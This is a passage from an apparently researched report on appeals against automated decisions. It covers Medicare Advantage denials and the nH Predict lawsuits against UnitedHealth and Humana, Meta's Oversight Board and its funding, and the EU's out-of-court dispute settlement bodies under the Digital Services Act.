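The Medicare Advantage figures look very different, partly because they concern requests for approval in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7 percent). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals. The insurers themselves fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals, or about 9 percent of all refusals. Reversal rates on appeal ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5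 percent at Centene.

| Group | Denials | Share of denials appealed to the insurer or agency | Share of those appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 85 million in-network claims | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million advance requests | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,029 advance requests | 6.4% | 28.7% |

None of the success rates in the table comes from an independent review organisation. In traditional Medicare the government pays for care directly and requires advance approval for only a few services, so its mix of cases differs too.

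People who appeal are not a random sample, so the 80.7 percent success rate on appeal is a poor estimate of how often insurers wrongly refuse care. A better estimate comes from a 2022 report by the federal health department's inspector general. The office reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals of advance approval, appealed or not, that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures are compatible, particularly since some appeals succeed because the doctor supplies a document that was missing the first time.

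The inspector general reported in 2018 that patients and providers appealed 1 percent of Medicare Advantage denials between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers reversed 75 percent of the denials appealed. The 1 percent figure includes refusals to pay for care already given, which helps explain why it is so far below 11.5 percent.

Many people do not know that they can appeal to someone outside their insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51 percent were unsure and 9 percent thought they did not. Among marketplace customers, 34 percent believed they had this right, compared with 58 percent of people on Medicare.

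### What nH Predict estimated

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 against UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company.

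The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several insurers. UnitedHealth has owned naviHealth since 2020. The tool compares a patient with similar patients in a database of about six million people and estimates how long she will stay in a skilled nursing facility. It also predicts how much her condition will improve, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and how likely she is to return to the hospital.

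Even an accurate estimate of the typical stay in a skilled nursing facility is a poor basis for deciding when to stop paying for a particular patient's care. If 1,000 similar patients had a median stay of 17 days, and all of those stays were necessary, an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off about 500 people too early. Medicare bases coverage on the individual patient's needs, requiring, among other conditions, that the patient need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that only such a facility can practically provide.

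### What the plaintiffs allege and how UnitedHealth replies

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, and that employees had to follow its estimates or risk being fired. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate, because appeals reversed more than 90 percent of its claim denials and more than 80 percent of its refusals of advance approval. No court has found these allegations to be true.

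The complaint bases the 90 percent figure only on denials that patients challenged, though news reports often call it the tool's "error rate." The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Together, these figures would mean that appeals reversed fewer than one denial in 500. They don't show how many of the other denials were wrong. The alleged 0.2 percent is close to the appeal rate on HealthCare.gov and far below the appeal rate for denied advance approval requests in Medicare Advantage.

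The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth defeats external review without violating any ruling. When a patient wins, the company allegedly issues a new denial soon after, so that she has to start again. If a case nears the end of the appeals process, the company allegedly pays, so that no final ruling reaches a court. The plaintiffs in a parallel case against the insurer Humana, which also used nH Predict, make the same allegations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, they also allege that Humana refused to show patients the tool's reports.

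UnitedHealth denies liability. The Minnesota ruling notes that in 2024 the company denied any use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a more specific account, describing the tool as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. Cases they cannot approve go to medical directors, who are licensed doctors. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. The company also states that coordinators have not used the tool for advance approvals since May 2023.

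The same filing acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to stay, though the coordinators have the final say over the dates. The tool can therefore influence when a patient's coverage comes into question, even if it doesn't deny coverage itself. If reviews cluster around the predicted discharge date, denials may cluster there too, even if each doctor judges the case honestly.

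### What the court has allowed

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let part of the Minnesota case go ahead. Medicare patients must normally complete every stage of appeal before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Tunheim waived the requirement, reasoning that, if the allegations were true, the repeated denials and late payments made the process futile, and that money paid later could not repair the harm to patients who had gone without care.

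The judge in the UnitedHealth case also dismissed five of the seven claims, because federal Medicare law displaces state rules on how insurers decide coverage. The remaining two rest on UnitedHealth's contract with its customers, which promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, but not whether the nH Predict algorithm was accurate or reasonable, because only Medicare law governs those questions. The Kentucky judge also let part of the case against Humana continue, but for a different reason, holding that the contract claims did not depend on any decision about benefits.

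In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| UnitedHealth must disclose | It may withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
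| Records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool | Overall company revenue and profits |
| Expected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Pay, evaluation and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |

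Elkins allowed requests for documents from before nH Predict came into use, partly because of a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This supports the plaintiffs' suspicions, but the software may not have caused the increase, because UnitedHealth had also handed the work to a new company with its own staff and procedures. Elkins did not rule on whether nH Predict was used to decide coverage.

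The plaintiffs have since argued, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that customers overpaid for insurance because their premiums were meant to pay for review by people. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. Elkins allowed this on 1 September, and UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) three days later.

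Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected customers. She expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. At the September hearing, she then extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence by a month, to 14 October, and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court has decided whether a computer ended Lokken's coverage, more than four years after his injury.

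### Whether an insurer's own doctor is independent

California lawmakers responded to such cases with SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which applies to health insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to judge medical necessity. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

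Texas and Arizona have passed related laws, but state laws of this kind do not apply to self-funded employer plans, and Tunheim's ruling shows that federal law leaves little room for state rules in Medicare Advantage. In 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use software to predict the length of a patient's stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

These rules help because a doctor can notice that a patient lives alone or that an infection has delayed recovery, and can lose their licence for gross misconduct. The rules also let software approve care quickly while a person checks the refusals, where a mistake does the most harm.

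The doctor who signs a refusal may work for the company that saves money by it. Federal rules for private plans prohibit insurers from basing pay, hiring or promotion on how likely a person is to support denials, but a length-of-stay target can also push staff toward denying care. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the goal applied to the average stay, a coordinator who gave one patient ten extra days would have had to cut about ten days from other patients' stays to meet it. The personnel records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce should show how the company judged its staff.

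In a lawsuit against another large insurer, Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let company doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the case. If the allegation is true, doctors formally made every decision, but the denials were automated in practice because nobody can read a medical file in a second.

According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth has about 122 medical directors and some 2,000 care coordinators, and the directors, who are doctors, see only the cases the coordinators have been unable to approve. The figures do not include how long a doctor spends on each case, which regulators would need to know to judge whether the review is real.

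Medicare Advantage insurers reverse four in five of the refusals that patients appeal, which is some evidence in their favour, since it shows that loyalty to the employer does not decide every case. A second reviewer inside the company evidently corrects many refusals when patients appeal and send better records. But most patients never appeal, so they are left with the decision of the first doctor, who had less information or took less care.

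A stronger financial conflict can arise in traditional Medicare. In January 2026 CMS began testing a programme called WISeR in six states, where private companies use AI and other technology to review requests for certain services. CMS designed the programme to pay the companies a share of the spending they avert, so they earn more when they refuse more. CMS requires a licensed clinician to confirm each refusal, but the clinician works for the company.

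### How well external review works

For an individual patient, external review by doctors can correct a bad automated decision more completely than a credit bureau's explanation or an ombudsman's recommendation. The reviewer doesn't have to find a fault in the software. If the reviewer finds that the patient needs ten more days of care, the insurer has to pay for them, whether the refusal came from a model, a fixed rule or an employee.

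Time is the main difficulty for a patient who is already in a nursing facility. A fast appeal can produce a ruling within days, but if she loses, she may owe the cost of every day since her coverage ended. At an illustrative price of $400 a day, a month of care costs $12,000. A family that cannot risk this may take her home before the ruling, and winning later will not restore the therapy she missed. A private plan's reviewer may take 45 days, which is more suitable for a dispute over an unpaid bill than for a patient who is currently ill.

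Winning an appeal also does not guarantee continued coverage. After a ruling that a patient needs care this week, the insurer can reassess her condition next week, and it must be able to because people recover. In the alleged cycle of new denials, insurers exploit this freedom. A regulator could require an insurer that loses an appeal to show what has changed in the patient's condition before it issues another denial.

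The reviewer's independence from the software also has a drawback. Because she judges medical need from the patient's file, she has no reason to ask for the tool's estimate and no way to notice that it has been predicting stays that are too short for everyone with a particular condition. The next patient with that condition gets the same estimate. The Minnesota court is unlikely to find such errors either, since Elkins considered the tool's data and rules irrelevant to a contract claim.

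Outside reviewers could help find such faults if insurers had to tell them which tool contributed to each refusal, and if CMS published the reversal rates for each tool. Because so few cases reach external review, regulators would also have to sample refusals that nobody appealed, as the inspector general did. That office published its findings almost three years after the week it examined, by which time the insurers could have changed their software several times.

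## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board voluntarily and has no legal duty to keep it. It announced the Board in 2018, when the company was called Facebook and faced criticism over the misuse of its users' data and its failure to curb hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members, who include academics, journalists and former politicians, review Meta's decisions to remove content from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave it up. Meta funds the Board and wrote the charter that gives it its powers, whereas financial ombudsmen, data protection authorities and medical reviewers get their powers from statutes.

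### From a removed post to a ruling

Software makes many of Meta's first decisions about posts. A program called a classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, Meta leaves the post up, sends it to a human reviewer or removes it automatically.

A user whose post Meta removes must first ask Meta to reconsider. If Meta stands by the removal, the user can appeal to the Board for free, and so can someone who reported a post that Meta left up. Meta can also refer cases itself. The Board chooses which cases to hear and, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, looks for those that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. A panel of members decides each case, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the ruling.

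The panel asks whether Meta followed its own rules and whether it met its human rights responsibilities. For the second question it applies a test from international law on free expression, under which a restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. The test was written for governments, and Meta accepted it voluntarily. The test allows the Board to overturn a removal that followed Meta's rules exactly. If the UK's current Bill passes, the financial ombudsman will lose the equivalent freedom wherever a specific FCA rule covers the complaint.

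Under the charter, Meta must restore or remove the post as the Board directs, unless this would break the law. Meta has complied, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years. But the Board's rulings bind Meta only because Meta agreed to be bound, and no regulator enforces them. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta may reject these recommendations but must answer them publicly within 60 days.

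### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Unlike the UK's financial ombudsman, the Board can choose a few interesting cases and leave the rest. For almost everyone who appeals to the Board, Meta's internal review remains final, unless they live in the EU and can use a dispute settlement body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which the Board's trust helped to start.

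Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board asks about a post. Meta therefore conceded almost half of the decided cases once the Board raised them. This suggests that Meta's internal review misses obvious mistakes, although the Board doesn't choose its cases at random.

The appeals are not spread evenly across Meta's users either. People in the United States, Canada and Europe submitted 58 percent of them in 2024. Central and South Asia accounted for 7 percent, although the region includes India, Facebook's largest national market. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 3 percent.

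The Board can rule within 30 days in urgent cases, but only two of its 2024 decisions were made this way. A user whose post is about next week's protest gains little from winning an appeal after the protest. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, argued in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* (2025) that the Board had done some good work but had taken on too few cases and could need most of a year to decide one. Newton also thought that most Facebook and Instagram users probably did not know the Board existed.

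### What Meta lets the Board see

The Board gets its evidence mainly by asking Meta questions. Under the charter, Meta can decline a request if it considers the information unnecessary, or if supplying it would be impractical or unlawful. The charter does not provide for default decisions, so the user does not automatically win when Meta fails to answer. In its five-year report, the Board describes its dealings with Meta as continuous advocacy and negotiation, and admits that it has less access than it wants.

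The Board can also ask only about things it knows exist. The public learned from a whistleblower about cross-check, a Meta programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. When the Board investigated, Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. Harmful posts by users in the programme had stayed up for days, when most people see them, and sometimes for weeks or months. The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta later reported that in the first half of 2023 it had cut the time taken on 90 percent of cross-check reviews by 96 percent from the previous half-year.

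Meta has been less forthcoming about its classifiers. The Board asked it to publish the level of certainty a classifier must reach before Meta removes a post without human review. Meta added general explanations to its website but has not fully met the request. In another case, Meta had wrongly removed three posts from opposing sides of the American abortion debate as threats of violence. The Board asked Meta to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rule against threats. Meta has not done so, and without the data the Board cannot tell whether the removals were isolated mistakes or the result of a fault in the system.

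### A breast cancer post and a police cartoon

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs to help women recognise the symptoms of breast cancer. Some showed nipples, which Meta's rules allowed for this purpose. Meta's software removed the post as nudity because it failed to detect the Portuguese text on the image that explained its purpose.

When the Board selected the case, Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, in January 2021, and overturned the removal. Accepting Facebook's argument would have let the company avoid any awkward ruling by conceding the case. The plaintiffs in the Minnesota lawsuit accuse UnitedHealth of doing something similar by paying claims that near the end of the appeals process.

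The ruling changed nothing for the user, who already had her post back, but Meta introduced a new classifier for health content after the Board urged it to improve how its software detects text in images. Over 28 days in 2023, the company sent an additional 1,000 posts about breast cancer to human reviewers instead of simply removing them, a rate of about 13,000 a year. Reviewers may still have removed some of these posts, and the Board did not report how many similar posts the software continued to remove. The Board pressed Meta on the same subject in a later case.

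One reviewer's mistake can also cause many wrongful removals. When a human reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank of banned images, and its software then removes every copy people post. In a case the Board decided in 2022, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Of the 215 people who appealed to Meta over the removal of their copies, 98 percent won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

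The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image whose removals are often reversed on appeal. Meta set up a team to manage the banks and a mechanism that detects sudden surges in wrongly matched posts. An overturn rate is a poor guide to the error rate of a whole system, but here all the appeals concern the same image, so a 98 percent success rate shows which entry needs correcting.

The Board has tried to measure the effect of its advice on other rules. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", next to the name of a person it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team found a 19.5 percent increase in daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. Wars in the Middle East may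 also have changed how often people used the word, and the team reported no comparison group that could separate that effect from the effect of the rule change.

### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

The Board's five-year report states that Meta has implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations, a figure MediaPost repeated in *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The annual report for 2024 gives a figure of 74 percent, but it also counts recommendations that Meta is working on or describes as something it already does. The Board's breakdown as of August 2025 shows how much the figure depends on what is counted.

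| Status | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports implementation or existing work, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

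The first four rows total 243, or 77 percent of the 317 recommendations, slightly more than the report's headline figure. Fewer than one in five recommendations have published evidence of full implementation, and about a third have evidence of full or partial implementation. Some of the 89 in progress may still be implemented, since changes to large systems take time, and the top two categories grew by 32 in a year.

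By Meta's own count, it had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). In the report's appendix, Meta gives each recommendation a level of commitment and a separate status, so it can mark a recommendation "complete" after implementing only part of it. It did this for at least six of the 21 recommendations it marked complete in the second half of 2025.

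One of the six concerned the Meta Content Library, a database of public posts that researchers can search. The Board wanted it to be as good as CrowdTangle, the tool it replaced. The Board's test for success was a survey in which at least 75 percent of researchers and journalists said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta's update describes improvements to the library and discussions with its users but gives no survey result. Meta then closed the recommendation. A host that can only recommend needs tests of this kind, because otherwise the operator decides when it has done enough.

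### The pilot on disabled accounts

Until 2026 the Board could rule on posts but not on account bans. Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Board co-chair Michael McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. A number that large must include a great many fake accounts, but McConnell describes a constant stream of messages from real people who cannot find out why they lost their accounts. A banned user can lose years of photographs and messages, and a small business can lose its customers.

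Co-chair Paolo Carozza told Engadget that the Board had discussed the problem with Meta for well over a year before Meta agreed to refer a test case (*Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*). The Board's ruling, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026), concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had permanently disabled in 2025. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. Meta acted on these threats only after she complained to employees she knew, and only at the second internal review.

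The Board upheld the ban but criticised how the process worked for both the person threatened and the account holder. Someone threatened in this way without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. The account holder received little useful warning. Meta had restricted his account ten times, but on Instagram this only blocks live broadcasts, and Meta has no temporary suspension there between that and a permanent ban. Meta's public explanations were also inconsistent. Meta stated on one page that a 30-day block on creating content could follow five strikes, the penalty points it gives for breaking its rules, and on another that it could follow ten.

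More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many commenters said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content although they had never posted any. Others said that nobody at Meta seemed to have read their appeals. The Board did not investigate these complaints, which came from people who chose to write in, but they show which cases the pilot left out. Meta picked a test case in which it had strong grounds for the ban. The banned man did not bring the appeal and made no statement to the Board. A case brought by someone who denied the accusation would have tested how Meta checks its software's findings.

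The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, but it set out principles, including that users should get clear reasons for a ban, be told what part automation played, and have a chance to explain themselves in writing. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reported that Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after reviewing the Board's proposals. Banned users still could not appeal to the Board because its charter and bylaws did not cover account complaints.

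### Who appoints the members and who pays

Kate Klonick, an American law professor, followed the Facebook team that designed the Board and described the team's work in *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020). The study considers separately whether the Board is independent in its jurisdiction, its members' judgement and its funding.

Members' judgement is fairly well protected. Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other founding members with them. Since then the Board has chosen new members itself, and trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, which the trustees can renew. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for ruling against Meta.

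Meta's money is held in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back. A company set up under the trust employs the staff and runs the budget. In 2025 the Board's co-chairs joined that company's managers so that one group could handle strategy, budget and operations. The change may make the Board more efficient, but it also gives the people who rule on Meta's decisions direct responsibility for a budget that Meta's next contribution will determine.

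Meta committed $130 million when the Board began and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost. Accounts of the 2024 commitment differ. Reuters, citing a Board blog post, reported at least $30 million a year for three years, while the Board's annual report mentions a $30 million contribution that would fund its operations through 2027.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028.

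Meta then made a new funding commitment on 28 May. In the Board's announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza wrote that it would secure operations through 2028 but did not give the amount. In the first Reuters report, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, Rooprai (2026) wrote that the Board had not disclosed the sum. In an updated Reuters report, Rooprai and Singh put it at $13 million and attributed the figure to the Board.

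If Meta had been paying $30 million a year, $13 million for one more year would be a cut of more than half, consistent with Platformer's report. The trust stops Meta from taking money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it cannot make Meta contribute as much next time. British banks, by contrast, must pay the ombudsman's levy each year even if they dislike its decisions.

### What Meta still controls

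The Board's defenders can point to a record that a captive body would be unlikely to have. Meta has obeyed its rulings on individual posts, and the Board has repeatedly criticised the company in public. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek credits the Board with meaningful independence from Meta and with real reforms to the company's content moderation. But she also points out, in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, that the Board has power over Meta only as far and as long as Meta allows.

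Meta decides what the Board may hear. Changing the charter requires Meta's agreement, so the Board could not extend its jurisdiction to accounts by itself. Meta can also withdraw a question it has sent to the Board. In 2022 it asked for advice on moderating posts about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing safety concerns. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* objected that Russia had been threatening platform employees long before the request. Critics had always feared that Meta would make the decisions itself once the stakes were high enough.

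In January 2025, without first asking the Board, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group with no connection to Meta's Board, called on the Board's members to resign. Its spokesperson Ben Wyskida said in Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025) that Meta had sidelined and ignored the members. They stayed, and in April 2025 the Board rebuked Meta for making the changes "hastily".

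Resigning would have ended the Board's binding rulings on individual posts and its right to a public answer to its recommendations. Staying also gave it some say over Meta's next steps. In November 2025 it agreed to advise Meta on extending Community Notes, a system of user-written corrections, beyond the United States. When Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, the Board saw advantages for free expression and warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026). Its advice came too late to affect Meta's decision to replace fact-checkers with Community Notes in the United States.

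Other platforms have not joined the scheme, although the Board has begun to offer its model to AI companies, most recently in its open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Because no rival is under the same scrutiny, Meta alone bears the cost and embarrassment, which makes it easier for Meta to leave.

The Board's co-chairs criticised Meta again on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections. Meta had wrongly taken action against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during Brazil's election. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why Meta had not put the No Kings accounts under cross-check, which would have required human review before Meta acted. It also complained that Meta still published no figures on how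 well its election measures worked, although the Board had asked for them after Brazil's 2022 election. The co-chairs responded with a public statement because both mistakes concerned accounts, and the accounts pilot had not given users a right to appeal.

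## The EU's dispute settlement bodies for online platforms

An Instagram user in the EU who loses her account can take the dispute outside Meta without Meta's permission. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives her this right and has applied in full since February 2024. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaints system, and Article 21 lets users turn to an outside body certified by a national regulator. Both articles cover decisions, by software or employees, to remove or demote a post, to suspend an account or stop it earning money, and to leave up a reported post. Platforms run by small companies are exempt.

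### From complaint to recommendation

Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may use software to help handle the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise, and the decision may not be solely automated. The platform must give its reasons and tell the user that she can take the dispute to an outside body.

The user does not have to complain to the platform first. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* confirms this. Most platforms accept it, according to *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the ODS Network, the certified bodies' association. The bodies point out that someone who reported a post would otherwise have to complain about it three times. The UK's financial ombudsman, by contrast, normally gives the firm eight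 weeks to answer. Skipping the internal stage saves the user time, but it means that outside bodies receive cases the platform could have corrected in minutes.

Some bodies let the platform reconsider its decision before they rule. User Rights, a Berlin body that specialises in social media, forwards the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse the decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms did so in 35.8 percent of the cases User Rights completed in 2025. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another.

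Users can choose any certified body that covers their platform and language, wherever in the EU it is based. Each member state's Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Digital Services Act, certifies the bodies established there. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the conditions. A body must have relevant expertise and fair, published rules, and must be independent of both platforms and users, including financially. It may not link its members' pay to the outcome of cases. Certification lasts up to five years, and the coordinator can renew or revoke it. By September 2026 there were eleven bodies, including an arm of Austria's media regulator and a Hungarian council that the national media authority helped to launch.

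A body normally has 90 days to rule, or 180 in a highly complex case. Its ruling is not binding. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, but the user can sue at any stage. The European Commission's 2020 draft would have made the rulings binding on platforms. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) attributes the change to fears that private bodies would take over the work of courts.

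### Who pays when the platform wins

Sources differ on when platforms must pay the fees. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish body that opened in September, announced that platforms would pay the costs of decisions against them. The Commission's guide mentions only that the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. Sullivan and colleagues write that the platform pays regardless of the result.

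Under Article 21(5), reproduced in Prighter's *Out-of-court dispute settlement*, a platform that loses bears all the body's fees and reimburses the user's other reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to repay the fees that the platform "paid or is to pay", unless the body finds that the user manifestly acted in bad faith. The article does not explicitly require a winning platform to pay, but this wording implies that it will have fees of its own. The article also allows a body to charge platforms reasonable fees, up to the body's costs, while users pay nothing or a nominal sum. A body may therefore charge a platform that wins, and the body's fee schedule determines how much.

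The Italian body publishes its prices in ADR Center's *Service Fees*.

| What happens to the case | Fee for the platform, excluding VAT |
|---|---|
| ADR Center rejects it as inadmissible | €0 |
| The platform backs down, or the parties settle, before a ruling | €250 |
| Ruling on a basic case (up to two hours' work) | €500 |
| Ruling on a complex case | Up to €1,500 |

The platform owes the €500 fee whether it wins, loses or never replies. The UK ombudsman also charges its £680 case fee regardless of the result, but a British bank must carry out a ruling that the customer accepts, whereas a platform can pay the €500 without changing its decision.

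At these prices, a platform saves €250 by conceding early. A single post is worth far less than that to a large company, so a platform that cared only about fees would restore every disputed post, including those that broke its rules. The wide range in early reversals at User Rights suggests that not all platforms do this. The ODS Network reports that some platforms reverse a decision after a body contacts them, then argue that no dispute existed and refuse to pay for the work already done.

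### A year of decisions in Dublin

The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Dublin-based Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It checks whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, including any exceptions the platform makes on human rights grounds. Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, it does not judge the rules themselves.

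The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and the rest lacked information or concerned subjects that the Centre does not cover, such as hacked accounts and copyright. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions on the eligible disputes, taking an average of 65 days.

If a platform does not supply the disputed material within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision in the user's favour. If the disputed post is still online, the Centre can instead review it through the user's link. Most decisions about material that is no longer publicly visible are therefore default decisions.

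| Dispute | Decisions | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturn rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported post left up | Over 3,200 | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | Nearly 1,800 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Over 5,000 | Nearly all | Under 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 7,378 (72%) | 2,907 (28%) | 59% |

Users won 88 percent of all decisions if defaults count as wins, and 59 percent of those in which the Centre saw the material. Only the lower figure reflects a judgement about what a platform did, and it measures how often the Centre overturned the decisions it reviewed, not how often platforms make mistakes.

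The mix of cases also affects the 59 percent overturn rate. About half of the reviewed cases, 1,433 of 2,907, concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of these. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote diversity in the media, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of those. If the three organisations brought exactly 1,000 cases, the rate for everyone else was about 54 percent.

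One of these organisations, the Slovak group digiQ, submitted posts in Slovak that attacked Roma, Muslims, Jews and other minorities. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84 percent of digiQ's reviewed cases, and found that most of the posts had escaped automated filtering or had never been assessed by the platform. A group that reports hundreds of posts can show that a platform's filters work badly in a language, which a user who reports a single insult cannot do. The Centre passed the three groups' cases to the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators meet, for a report on systemic risks.

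The Centre's figures do not separate decisions made by software from decisions made by people.

### Suspended accounts

The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts on all the platforms it covers in June 2025. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 such disputes, of which over 5,000 fell within its scope. It reviewed the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. More than 4,600 of the eligible disputes concerned Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100.

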